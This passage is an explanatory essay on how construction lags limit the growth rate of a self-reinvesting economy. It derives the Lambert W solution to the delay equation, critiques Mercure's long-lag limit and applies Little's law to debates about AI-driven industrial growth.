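# Growth with Reinvestment Lags: How Construction Delays Limit the Doubling Time of a Self-Expanding Economy

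## Reinvestment, doubling times and the delay before new capital produces

A reinvestment lag is the time between committing output to new capital, such as a factory, and that capital starting to produce. Economists have studied such delays since the 1930s, at first to explain booms and slumps, and artificial intelligence has renewed interest in them. If AI systems and robots could do all the work that people do, machines could build more machines, and how fast they did so would determine how fast physical production grew. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates from US industrial data that such an economy could double its output roughly every year. But most factories take one to two years to build, according to Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The mathematics of growth with a delay determines whether an economy can double its output in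 less time than it takes to build a factory.

### Capital, output and doubling time

Capital is the stock of made things that help to produce other things, such as buildings, machine tools, power stations and robots. Output is what the economy produces in a year. The saving share, s, is the fraction of output that goes into new capital, and people consume the rest. Depreciation, δ, is the fraction of the capital stock that wears out in a year.

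Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines, and everything is measured in machines. They produce goods worth 50 machines a year, so output per unit of capital, A, is 0.5. (In 2022, US manufacturing produced value equal to a little under half of its physical capital, according to numbers that Davidson and Hadshar cite in *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay on robots that build robots. Human workers contributed to that output.) The owners consume a fifth of the output and save four-fifths, which buys 40 new machines. Ten old machines wear out that year, so the stock rises by 30, to 130. The next year every quantity is 1.3 times as large, so the owners add 52 machines, scrap 13 and end with 169. A year later they have about 220. This growth is exponential because the stock increases by the same fraction, 30%, each year.

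Counting once a year amounts to assuming that new machines stand idle until New Year's Day. If each one starts work the moment the economy pays for it, the stock grows continuously, as K(t) = K(0)·e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, here 0.3 per year. After one year there are 135 machines instead of 130. The doubling time is the T for which e^(gT) = 2, so

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

The doubling time in the example is 2.3 years. With yearly counting it would be 2.6 years, and the four-month difference comes entirely from when the new machines begin to work.

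| Growth rate g (per year) | Increase over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 23 years |
| 0.10 | 11% | 6.9 years |
| 0.26 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 0.69 | 100% | 1 year |
| 1.39 | 300% | 6 months |

The 30% row matters because many economists who write about AI use that growth rate as the threshold for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest earlier value. Growth of 30% a year is about ten times the pace of today's rich economies.

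### The AK model

The machine economy above is a case of the AK model, which takes its name from its one assumption about production: output equals A times K, with A constant. Saving adds sAK to the stock each year and wear removes δK, so the rate of change of capital, K', is

K' = sAK − δK.

Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − δ.

The product sA is the reinvestment rate a, the new capital that the economy pays for each year per unit of working capital. In the example, a is 0.4 and g is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the economic models, interprets A in an economy of self-copying machines as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

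The model differs from others in that A does not fall as K rises, so the millionth machine adds as much output as the hundredth. A higher saving share therefore raises the growth rate permanently. If the owners in the example consumed nothing, g would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the stock would double every 1.7 years for as long as they continued to reinvest everything.

Payback time and doubling time are easy to confuse. Davidson and Hadshar offer a rule of thumb in which a factory worth $1 billion that yields $1 billion of new capital a year implies a doubling time of one year. In the AK model with A = 1, full saving and no wear, the doubling time is 0.69 years, because the model assumes that new capital immediately starts producing more capital. The rule of thumb leaves out this compounding within the year, but it is fine for orders of magnitude.

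### Why labour gets in the way

No economy has grown like this for long, because machines need people to run them. The standard description is Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, which *The discrete Solow model with time-to-build* (Matsumoto, Molnár and Szidarovszky, 2025) sets out in its simplest form. Output is K^α·L^(1−α), where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and α lies between 0 and 1. If α is one third, doubling the machines with the same workforce raises output by only 26%. Doubling output takes eight times as many machines, and eight times as many then wear out. Eventually all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines and equipping new workers, and capital and output then grow at the same rate as the workforce. Saving more raises output but not the long-run growth rate.

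Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker more effective, by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek. Binder also describes labor as the limit on growth, since building more factories today would be of little use with nobody to staff them. So people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

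In general, whether capital accumulation alone can sustain growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily one can replace the other. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that, for a standard class of production functions, if this elasticity is below one, only progress that makes labour more productive can sustain growth. Capital accumulation alone can be enough if the elasticity is above one. Trammell and Korinek interpret the present evidence as showing an elasticity no greater than one.

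Machines that do everything a worker does would change that number. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models them as an additional input, made up of computing hardware and robots, that substitutes perfectly for human labour. An economy can manufacture this input just as it manufactures lathes. Erdil and Besiroglu call labour "accumulable" in this case, meaning that output can buy more of it. Output can then buy more of every input, and because doubling all of them doubles output, the economy again follows Y = AK.

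Land, ores and anything else in fixed supply would still cause diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%. If that share held steady at 5%, doubling all the machines would multiply output by 1.93 instead of 2, and after ten doublings each machine would produce about 29% less than at the start. The AK model is therefore a decent approximation for quite a few doublings, but not indefinitely. It also assumes that AI and robots fully replace labour, and whether they ever will is a question about technology.

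### Ordering capital and receiving it

In K' = sAK − δK, both K's on the right-hand side are today's. Output that the owners save this morning is a working machine this morning. Real investment does not behave like that, and the first economist to build the delay into a mathematical model of the whole economy was Michał Kalecki, a Pole who had come to economics from engineering. Kalecki (1935), in *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles*, split every investment into three stages. A firm orders equipment, producers make it, and at last they deliver it. Kalecki's name for the time from order to delivery was the "gestation period", and economists now often say "time to build". Writing τ for the lag, I for orders and D for deliveries, the rule is

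D(t) = I(t − τ).

The capital that arrives today is what firms ordered τ years ago. Capital ordered since then is still work in progress, which absorbs resources but does not yet produce. If firms order 40 machines a year and each takes 0.6 years to arrive, then at any moment 24 machines have been ordered but not yet delivered.

The 0.6 years is Kalecki's own estimate. His paper, reprinted in the *Collected Works of Michal Kalecki* (1990), draws on German data showing that building projects took about eight months to complete and machinery took about six months to arrive after it was ordered. Kalecki knew that a single lag was a simplification, an average over projects of very different lengths.

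Kalecki built the model to explain business cycles in an economy he assumed had no long-run growth. When orders recover after a slump, the stock of equipment keeps shrinking for a while, because the equipment now being delivered was ordered during the slump, when orders were low. Scarce equipment keeps profits per machine high, which encourages still more orders. By the time most of these orders are delivered, firms have ordered too much, and the process runs in reverse. With Kalecki's estimates, a delay of a few months produces a full cycle of ten years. A lag of 0.3 years shortens the cycle to 7.1 years, and a lag of 0.9 years lengthens it to 12.5. The inputs were rough, and Kalecki claimed only that plausible values gave cycles of about the observed length, 8 to 12 years. Matsumoto and colleagues credit Kalecki with first showing that delays in making and installing capital can cause cycles,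 and they trace a long line of later work that adds such delays to Solow's model.

The same device fits the AK model. If capital starts to produce τ years after the economy commits output to it, today's additions depend on the working capital of τ years ago:

K'(t) = aK(t − τ) − δK(t).

This is a delay-differential equation, in which the present rate of change depends on an earlier state as well as the present one. In an ordinary differential equation, the rate depends only on the present state, so the number of machines running today is enough to predict the whole future. With a delay, two economies that each have 100 machines running today will diverge over the next few months if one has many more machines on order and the other has none. Predicting either one requires its history over the preceding interval of length τ.

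An economy with a lag can be described by a single growth rate. Kalecki found that the starting history has less and less influence on the shape of the movement, and that one pattern eventually dominates whatever that history was. For the AK economy, Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, proved that there is exactly one steady growth path and that the economy approaches it through oscillations.

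### The dispute over build times

Some people argue that construction times rule out explosive growth from AI. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one or a power plant takes two to three. On this argument, factories cannot produce robots until they are finished, so an economy whose factories take two years to build cannot double every few months. Davidson and Hadshar, who expect very fast growth, raise a similar concern in *The Industrial Explosion*. They first calculate that a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction in about five months, then object that doubling the robot population at that pace would require building new factories in weeks, about fifty times faster than the usual one to two years, and probably at a very large extra cost.

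The other camp replies that an economy can build many factories at the same time. If it can pay to start four new factories for every one it already has, it will own five times as many in two years. That is a doubling about every ten months, even though no factory takes less than two years to build. On this view, build time determines when a given factory opens but not how many open together, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. Two published models give this view some support, but not in its strongest form, because delays still reduce growth in both. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years in adding AI workers bring "only a minor reduction" in predicted growth, and Binder's automated economy still doubles in well under two years with construction lags included.

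The formula g = sA − δ does not include the delay τ, so it cannot show how the delay affects growth. Suppose an economy can run any number of projects at once but can build them only with the output of its existing capital, and each project starts producing τ years after the economy commits that output. What is the growth rate g then?

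## The growth rate under one fixed lag

Leave depreciation out for now. An economy with working capital K pays for aK of new capital each year, and every purchase starts producing exactly τ years later, so

K'(t) = aK(t − τ).

Without a lag, g would equal a. With a lag of τ, g satisfies g = a·e^(−gτ), which makes it smaller than a but still greater than zero. For example, an economy that reinvests at 0.8 per year doubles about every ten months if new capital works at once, but every 17 months if new capital takes a year to start producing.

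### Deriving the formula

The standard way to solve an equation like this is to assume an exponential solution and find which exponentials satisfy the equation. *On the Lambert W Function* (Corless, Gonnet and colleagues, 1996) does this for the same equation, with the lag as the unit of time.

Suppose K(t) = K(0)·e^(gt). The left side of the equation, the rate of change of K, is then g·K(0)·e^(gt). The right side is a times the capital of τ years ago, or a·K(0)·e^(g(t−τ)), which equals a·K(0)·e^(gt)·e^(−gτ). Dividing both sides by K(0)·e^(gt) leaves

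g = a·e^(−gτ).

This is the characteristic equation. The factor e^(−gτ) is the working capital of τ years ago as a fraction of today's. It appears because the smaller economy of τ years ago paid for the capital arriving today. With a = 0.8 and a one-year lag, g is 0.49. If 100 machines are working today, about 61 were working a year ago. The economy was then paying for new machines at a rate of 0.8 × 61 ≈ 49 a year, and those machines are arriving now. Adding 49 machines a year to a stock of 100 is growth at a rate of 0.49, which matches the solution of the equation.

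The unknown g is on both sides, and no rearrangement with ordinary functions isolates it. But multiplying both sides by τ·e^(gτ) gives

gτ·e^(gτ) = aτ,

where the unknown appears only in the form w·e^w. The Lambert W function undoes exactly that operation: W(x) is the number w for which w·e^w = x. So gτ = W(aτ), and

g = W(aτ)/τ.

The Lambert W function goes back to a series that Johann Lambert published in 1758 and Leonhard Euler reworked. Corless and colleagues proposed the modern name, taking the W from the mathematics software Maple, and they describe delay equations as perhaps its most significant use. Most mathematical software includes the function. It is also easy to calculate by hand with Newton's method, the typical way to compute it according to Corless and Jeffrey in *The Lambert W Function*. The method starts from any reasonable guess w and subtracts (w·e^w − x)/((1 + w)·e^w)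 to get a better one. For W(0.8), one step from a guess of 0.5 gives 0.490, which is correct to three decimal places.

The lag and the reinvestment rate enter the equation for gτ only through their product, aτ, which is the amount of new capital that a unit of working capital pays for during one lag. If aτ is 0.8, each machine pays for four-fifths of another machine in the time a new one takes to arrive. An economy with a one-week lag and a reinvestment rate of 0.8 per week therefore follows the same path as one with a one-year lag and a rate of 0.8 per year, but 52 times as fast.

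### Why one growth rate wins

The characteristic equation has exactly one real solution. As g increases from zero, the left side rises steadily from zero while the right side falls steadily from a towards zero, so the two sides are equal at exactly one positive value of g. No negative g works, because the left side would be negative and the right side positive.

The equation also has infinitely many complex solutions, of the form s = x + iy. Each adds an oscillation to the path of capital, with growth rate x and a frequency set by y. Every oscillation grows more slowly than the main path, e^(gt), or dies out, so none matters in the long run. To see why, suppose some complex solution had x at least as large as g. Its size, |s|, equals a·e^(−xτ), which would then be at most a·e^(−gτ), or g. But the size of a complex number with a non-zero imaginary part is always greater than its real part,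 so |s| would also be greater than x, and therefore greater than g, which is a contradiction. With a = 0.8 and a one-year lag, even the most persistent oscillation shrinks by more than four-fifths every year.

The economy's starting history therefore affects how much capital it ends up with and how uneven its first doublings are, but not its long-run growth rate. Cepeda-Gomez and Michiels (2014), in *Some Special Cases in the Stability Analysis of Multi-Dimensional Time-Delay Systems*, note that this property is well established for a single delay equation. They also show that the usual extension of the Lambert W method to several linked equations can fail, so an economy with many industries needs a different method.

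Steady exponential growth is possible only if a is positive. *Modified Neoclassical Growth Models with Delay* (Ferrara, Guerrini and Mavilia, 2013) reviews the effects of adding a lag to Solow's growth model, in which capital has diminishing returns. Close to the level where capital stops growing, the same characteristic equation applies, but a is negative because any extra capital wears out faster than its output can replace it. The lag doesn't change that level. It can only turn a smooth approach into a cycle, which happens once the lag reaches π/2 divided by the size of a (about 16 years if a is −0.1 per year).

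The lag does not change the steady-state level, because capital τ years ago equals today's when nothing is growing. In a growing AK economy, capital τ years ago is smaller than today's, so the lag lowers the growth rate for as long as growth continues.

### Adding depreciation

If working capital wears out at a rate δ, the equation becomes K'(t) = aK(t − τ) − δK(t). The same exponential guess gives

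g + δ = a·e^(−gτ).

Multiplying both sides by τ·e^((g+δ)τ) turns this into (g + δ)τ·e^((g+δ)τ) = aτ·e^(δτ), and so

g = W(aτ·e^(δτ))/τ − δ.

Cepeda-Gomez and Michiels give the same solution in general form, for any equation with one delayed term and one undelayed term.

The economy of 100 machines from the introduction has a = 0.4 and δ = 0.1. It doubles every 2.3 years with no lag, every 3.1 years with a one-year lag and every 3.9 years with a two-year lag. A lag slows growth but can't turn it into decline, because g is positive whenever a is greater than δ, which means the economy can more than replace its worn-out capital.

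Depreciation reduces growth less with a lag than without one. With a = 0.8 and a one-year lag, wear of 10% a year lowers g from 0.490 to 0.424, a drop of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 10 without the lag. When an economy grows more slowly, its size one lag ago is closer to its current size, so the lag slows growth less, which partly offsets the wear.

In *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling*, a survey that includes the AK model with a fixed lag, Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues (2025) instead subtract depreciation from the total of working and unfinished capital. In effect, only net investment passes through the lag, and the equation becomes g = (a − δ)·e^(−gτ). With the same numbers, g is 0.447 instead of 0.424, and the doubling time is 1.55 years instead of 1.64. This difference of about a month is negligible next to the uncertainty about a, but it is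 worth checking which version each model uses before comparing their results.

### What a lag costs

The table shows the effect of different lags on an economy that reinvests at 0.8 per year, again without depreciation.

| Lag τ (years) | aτ | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time (years) | Share of capital working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 74% |
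| 1 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 1.41 | 61% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 1.84 | 47% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.24 | 2.88 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.16 | 4.32 | 20% |

A two-year lag more than doubles the doubling time, so build time affects growth even when projects can run in parallel. But an economy can still double in less time than it takes to build a factory. It doubles in less than two years with a two-year lag and in 4.3 years with a ten-year lag.

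The economy doubles in exactly one lag when gτ = ln 2. Substituting this into gτ·e^(gτ) = aτ gives aτ = 2·ln 2, or about 1.39. The economy therefore doubles in less time than one project takes if each unit of working capital pays for more than 1.39 new units during one lag. This requires a to be above 0.69 per year with two-year factories and above 1.39 per year with one-year factories. The threshold is lower for slower factories because the doubling time is compared with a longer lag. For any given a, slower factories still mean slower growth.

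There is also a simple limit on how much damage a lag can do. Since e^(−gτ) is never less than 1 − gτ, the characteristic equation implies that g is at least a(1 − gτ), which rearranges to

1/g ≤ 1/a + τ.

Multiplying this by ln 2 shows that a lag adds at most 0.69 of its own length to the doubling time. A two-year lag can never add more than 1.4 years, however productive the economy is, and in the table it adds just under one year. For short lags, the actual increase is close to the limit. A six-month lag adds 3.6 months, against a maximum of 4.2.

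In the introduction's example, an economy starts four two-year factories for every one it has and so doubles about every ten months. This assumes that it can pay for all four on the first day. Suppose instead that each factory earns the price of four more over the two years, and that the economy spends the money as it comes in. Then a is 2 per year, aτ is 4, and the doubling time is nearly 14 months. With parallel building, the doubling time is still well under the two-year construction time, but having to earn the money first adds about four months to each doubling.

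### Capital that is paid for but does not yet work

On the steady path, work in progress is everything ordered in the last τ years, which adds up to K·(e^(gτ) − 1) if nothing wears out. Adding the working capital, K, gives a total of K·e^(gτ). The share of all committed capital that is working is therefore

e^(−gτ).

This is the same factor as in the characteristic equation, which gives that equation a second reading: the growth rate equals the reinvestment rate times the working share. In the economy with a one-year lag, 61% of the capital is working, and 61% of 0.8 is 0.49. For every 100 machines in operation, the owners have paid for another 63 that are still on order. (With depreciation in the form used above, the working share is somewhat lower than e^(−gτ), because machines in operation wear out while those on order do not. At 10% wear it is 60% instead of 65%.)

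In the model by Fabbri and colleagues, k(t) is all the capital the economy has committed by time t, finished or not, while output depends on k(t − τ), the part that has had time to start working.

Faster growth makes the working share of capital smaller, so a lag hurts fast-growing economies much more than slow ones. At 3% annual growth, a one-year lag leaves only about 3% of capital in progress. An economy that doubles once per lag has half its capital in progress, and one that doubles three times per lag has seven-eighths in progress.

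All of this assumes that the economy pays for each project in full on the day it starts. Builders usually spread their spending over the construction period, which reduces the amount tied up.

### A ceiling that rises with the logarithm of productivity

Suppose the lag stays at one year while the economy becomes ten, a hundred and a thousand times better at producing new capital.

| Reinvestment rate a (per year) | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time | Doubling time with no lag | Share of capital working |
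|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 17 months | 10 months | 61% |
| 8 | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 1 month | 20% |
| 80 | 3.21 | 2.6 months | 3 days | 4% |
| 800 | 5.06 | 50 days | 8 hours | 0.6% |

A thousandfold increase in *a* multiplies the growth rate by about ten. In the last row, the economy has 157 machines on order for every one in operation.

The reason is easiest to see after taking logarithms of gτ·e^(gτ) = aτ:

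gτ + ln(gτ) = ln(aτ).

Each tenfold increase in a adds ln 10, about 2.3, to the right side, which is split between gτ and ln(gτ). In the table, g rises by 1.1, then 1.6, then 1.8, and these steps approach 2.3 as g grows. For large x, Corless and colleagues' expansion of W(x) begins ln x − ln(ln x) + ln(ln x)/ln x. At x = 800, these three terms sum to 5.07, and the exact value is 5.06.

So the lag by itself sets no maximum growth rate. For any target, however extreme, some value of a is high enough to reach it. What the lag does is make fast growth exponentially expensive. To double in 1/k of the lag, gτ has to equal k·ln 2, and therefore

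aτ = k·ln 2·2^k.

Without a lag, the same doubling time would need aτ = k·ln 2. The lag multiplies the required aτ by 2^k because the economy doubles k times while each project is under way. The capital stock that funded the projects finishing today was 1/2^k the size of today's stock, so each unit of it had to fund 2^k times as much new capital as it would without a lag.

| Target doubling time, with a one-year lag | a needed (per year) | a needed with no lag |
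|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 44 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 34,000 | 8.3 |
| 1 week | 1.6 × 10^17 | 36 |

In the one-month row, each machine has to earn the price of a new one about every 15 minutes. Nobody proposes an economy like the one in the one-week row, which is there only to show how the formula behaves.

This qualifies the argument that an economy whose factories take two years to build can't double every few months. Such growth is logically possible, but doubling every three months means doubling eight times per lag, which needs a reinvestment rate *a* of about 710 per year. Each factory's output would have to pay for about two new factories a day. The argument is therefore strong for any economy in which capital takes months or years to pay for itself, and it fails only if capital becomes hundreds of times more productive. Construction times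 alone can't settle whether that will happen, because it depends on how high *a* can go.

For a given technology and lag, the growth rate has a ceiling. The reinvestment rate is sA, and the saving share s can't exceed 1, so an economy that grows only out of its own output can't permanently grow faster than W(Aτ)/τ, ignoring wear. Fabbri and colleagues interpret the corresponding root of their equation as the economy's "maximal attainable growth rate" and also as its real interest rate. The logarithmic relation determines how far this ceiling moves when A or τ changes.

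### Raising productivity or shortening the lag

Economists measure this kind of sensitivity with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Taking logarithms of the characteristic equation gives ln g = ln a − gτ. Changing a and τ slightly, and collecting the terms that contain the change in g, gives

elasticity of g with respect to a = 1/(1 + gτ)

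elasticity of g with respect to τ = −gτ/(1 + gτ).

Corless and colleagues derive the condition number of the Lambert W function, 1/(1 + W), which measures how strongly a small relative error in x affects W(x). Since gτ = W(aτ), the elasticity of g with respect to a is the same expression.

The sizes of the two elasticities always add up to 1, because raising a by 1% and shortening the lag by 1% makes everything in the economy happen 1% faster, which raises g by 1%. The split differs between economies, and the lag's share is gτ times as large as the share of a.

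With a = 0.8 and a one-year lag, the elasticity of the growth rate is 0.67 with respect to a and −0.33 with respect to the lag. Raising a by 10% increases the growth rate by 6.5%, while cutting the lag by 10% increases it by 3.4%. With a = 800, the same increase in a raises the growth rate by 1.6%, and the same cut in the lag raises it by 9.2%. The two elasticities are equal in size when gτ = 1, which is when aτ is about 2.72 and the doubling time is 0.69 times the lag.

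*The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, Binder's sequel to the estimates in the introduction, makes the same point about its own model, in which lags matter more at higher growth rates. Its central estimate for the economy's maximum rate of self-reproduction is between 1 and 2 per year. With a one-year lag and a rate of 1 per year, changing the lag by a given percentage would matter as much as changing *a* by the same percentage. At 2 per year, it would matter twice as much.

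The ratio gτ also measures the value of faster construction. Suppose a builder can finish 10% sooner but charges more, so the same output buys less new capital. In the economy with a = 0.8 and a one-year lag, growth is unchanged if the price rises by 5%, and at any higher price the economy grows faster with the original lag. At gτ = 5, even a 1% reduction in the lag would justify paying nearly 5% more. An economy that grows very fast relative to its build times therefore has good reason to spend heavily on shortening them.

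### Testing Mercure's limit for long construction times

Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, derived a maximum expansion rate with a construction delay while studying how quickly new technologies such as cars or wind turbines replace old ones. The method comes from the study of human populations, with factories in place of parents. An industry sells its products, reinvests part of the income in new production capital and waits for a time b₀ before that capital starts to produce. The maximum rate is how fast the industry could grow if it had no competitors and customers bought everything it made.

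The answer is an equation of the same form as the one above:

λ = RP·e^(−λb₀).

R is the amount of production capital the industry buys per unit sold, and P is the number of units a unit of capital makes per year. Their product RP is the reinvestment rate a, and b₀ is the lag τ. The unknown λ is the growth rate g plus the depreciation rate δ, because capital in Mercure's model starts to wear out on the day the industry pays for it, even while it is still under construction. The exact solution is therefore g = W(aτ)/τ − δ. With a = 0.8, a one-year lag and 10% depreciation, growth is 0.39, compared with 0.42 if depreciation begins only when the capital starts operating.

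Mercure notes that the equation generally has to be solved numerically, and uses approximations to find which delay matters most. For short construction times, the approximation is 1/λ = 1/a + τ, which is the same as the limit derived above. It works well. For example, if τ is half a year and a is 0.8, it gives λ = 0.57, while the exact value is 0.59.

Mercure concludes that for long construction times, the growth rate λ approaches 1/τ, where τ is the construction time. If that were right, then ignoring depreciation, no industry could grow faster than 1/τ, or double in less than 0.69 of its construction time, no matter how productive it was.

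The exact formula has no such limit. Since λτ = W(aτ), λ equals 1/τ only at the single point where aτ is about 2.72, and it continues to rise beyond that:

| aτ | Exact λτ | λτ in Mercure's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.61 | 1 |
| 80 | 3.21 | 1 |
| 800 | 5.06 | 1 |

Mercure's mistake is to replace the exponential curve with a straight line that fits it near λτ = 1, and then let aτ become very large, which moves λτ far from 1. Mercure also makes an algebraic slip. The straight-line approximation should give λ = 2/(e/a + τ), which approaches 2/τ instead of 1/τ. That limit is equally spurious, because no straight line follows the curve that far.

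Mercure also considers the case where aτ is large and growth falls to zero because the industry can barely maintain its existing capital. In the model, this happens only if construction is very slow. If equipment lasts 20 years on average and a is 0.8, growth stops when construction takes 55 years. Elsewhere in the same derivation, Mercure assumes that equipment lasts much longer than it takes to build, and under that assumption a large aτ means rapid growth relative to the lag.

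The rule of thumb λ ≈ 1/τ is within 25% of the exact λ as long as aτ is between 1.8 and 5. With a two-year lag, this range covers reinvestment rates from 0.9 to 2.5 per year, so the rule would be a reasonable first guess for many of the economies in this debate.

In the model, some projects finish every day, and their income pays for new ones while the rest are still under construction. Mercure explains the limit by saying that a firm must wait for its expansion projects to finish and bring in income before it can start new ones, but that describes a firm with one project at a time, or one whose projects all finish together.

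## Project time and project volume: what unlimited parallel building can and cannot do

Mercure's firm, which finishes one expansion before it starts the next, completes one project per construction period. If it ran fifty projects at once, it would complete fifty per period, but each would still take just as long. Engineers call the time one project takes from start to finish latency, and the number of projects finished per unit of time throughput. People who argue about build times and explosive growth often draw conclusions about throughput from facts about latency, or assume that latency stops mattering once throughput has no limit.

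### Latency, throughput and Little's law

Large bakeries bake bread on a conveyor belt that runs through a long oven. Suppose the oven holds 300 loaves and each loaf spends 30 minutes inside, so the latency is 30 minutes and the throughput is 600 loaves an hour. If the bakery adds an identical oven, throughput doubles to 1,200 loaves an hour, but each loaf still takes 30 minutes to bake. If it instead replaces its oven with one that bakes in 15 minutes but holds only 150 loaves, latency halves and throughput stays at 600. Baking time alone therefore doesn't determine how much bread the bakery makes.

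The missing quantity is the number of loaves in the oven, which equals throughput multiplied by latency. This is Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, who published a proof in 1961. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a proof in a few lines. It can be applied to a day that begins and ends with the oven empty, by adding up the minutes that all the loaves spend inside. Dividing this total by the length of the day gives the average number of loaves in the oven. Dividing it by the number of loaves gives the average baking time. The average number of loaves in the oven therefore equals the average baking time multiplied by the number of loaves per day. Little explains that someone standing in a queue adds to the number of people waiting and to the total waiting time at the same moment.

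For construction, the law is

work in progress = throughput × latency.

An aircraft maker that delivers 50 planes a month, each of which takes four months to assemble, has 200 planes on its floor. Little calls these three quantities "quite different" measures of performance because one manager may want many planes a month, another short waits and a third small inventories.

With unlimited parallel building, work in progress can grow without limit while latency stays the same. Real builders often can't do this. If a contractor has enough crews to finish ten factories a year, the average factory takes one year when ten are under construction and three years when thirty are. The contractor finishes ten a year either way, though *Little's Law*, an introduction to the formula for people who run large construction projects, describes a common belief that starting more work gets more work finished.

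Order backlogs have the same cause. A turbine maker that finishes 50 turbines a year and has 200 orders waiting will quote four years for delivery, even if it can make a turbine in months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, in which Binder assigns a separate lag to each industry, leaves out the multi-year backlogs for aircraft, turbines and transformers because they reflect queues. More turbine factories would shorten the queue but not the time it takes to make a turbine, which is the only part of the wait that belongs in τ.

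### Work in progress in a growing economy

In a growing economy, Little's law gives the wrong amount of work in progress if it uses today's rate of completions or starts. On the steady path with no depreciation, new capital starts working at a rate of gK per year, and multiplying this by the lag gives gKτ. But work in progress, as the last section showed, is K(e^(gτ) − 1), the amount by which working capital will grow over one lag. Written as a series, this is K times gτ + (gτ)²/2 + (gτ)³/6 and so on, so gKτ is only the first term and is always too low. This is because the projects finishing today began when the economy was smaller and was starting fewer of them. Multiplying the rate of starts, aK, by the lag gives too high a figure, because most unfinished projects began when the rate of starts was lower than it is today. The table compares these figures for an economy with 100 working factories.

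| Growth over one lag | Completions × latency | Actual work in progress | Starts × latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 63% | 49 | 63 | 80 |
| 100% | 69 | 100 | 139 |
| 544% | 186 | 544 | 1,200 |

At today's growth rates the difference is negligible, but in a very fast economy, estimates of build time based on the number of building sites would be badly wrong. In the last row, dividing work in progress by yearly completions gives a build time of 2.9 years, and dividing it by yearly starts gives 5.4 months, when the true figure is exactly one year. Kim and Whitt (2013), in *Estimating Waiting Times with the Time-Varying Little's Law*, study this bias in queues. They find that dividing the number waiting by the arrival rate can give a significantly wrong waiting time when arrivals change over time and service is slow, and they correct the estimate using the recent history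 of arrivals. For a fixed lag, the corrected formula is that work in progress equals τ times the average rate of starts over the last τ years.

Little also proves a version of the law that is exact over any finite period, even one that begins and ends with work under way. In that version, "waiting time" means only the time projects spend in progress during the period. In the economy of the last row, the average waiting time defined this way never exceeds 5.4 months, however long the period, because most of the factories the economy has ever started are still unfinished.

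### The argument from slow factories

Here is a simple argument that construction times rule out fast growth:

1. Producing much more requires new factories.
2. A factory takes two years to build.
3. So nothing that investors decide today can raise output much for two years.
4. So output can't double in much less than two years.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Output over the next two years depends on the projects already under way, and there may be any number of those. The conclusion would hold if builders had to finish each round of factories before starting the next and each round could at most double the total.

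The argument fails most clearly when the money for construction comes from outside the growing sector. Suppose a government starts one factory this month, doubles the rate of new starts every three months and covers the cost from taxes on the rest of the economy. The first factory opens in two years, and from then on the number opening also doubles every three months. Capital K follows K'(t) = S(t − τ), where S is the rate of starts and τ is the build time. Because S doesn't depend on K, capital ends up growing as fast as S does, whatever the lag. The build time does delay the whole path by two years, and starts double eight times in that period, so at any given date the government has about 1/256 as many factories as it would with instant construction.

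Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a commentary on a scenario of very fast AI progress that he helped write, gives a wartime example. During the Second World War, the US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the factory was producing a bomber every hour. Alexander credits near-unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories. The project combined a three-year wait with very high output afterwards.

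Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find the same pattern in a forecast. In their scenario, robots become able to do most manual work, money is practically unlimited, and people still run the factories. Construction imposes a "hard latency" before output can rise much above its existing trend, and after that the volume depends on how many production lines run side by side. Making ten million humanoid robots a year, about 600 times the 2025 figure, would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas. Demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year in this scenario. Much of 2028 goes into building capacity, but they still consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030. That is an average doubling time of six to eight months, about as long as the fastest builders need for one factory. The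 tightest limit they identify is on throughput, because the world currently makes enough high-precision gearboxes for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Outside money can also relax limits like that one. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on data-centre construction, considers a case in which the largest technology companies pay $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of power generation to get it sooner. The extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of the turbine makers' capital spending at current rates. The essay argues that paying double might easily be worth it, since generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost.

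All of these cases depend on a large economy outside the growing sector. Twenty car-sized factories are a small purchase for the world. But if the aim is to double the world's capital stock, there is no outside economy to pay for it.

### Who makes the argument, and how far they take it

Alexander describes "skeptical futurists" who expect factory build times and regulation to spread the effects of AI over decades. People who make the argument about build times under their own names usually cite other obstacles too, or hedge.

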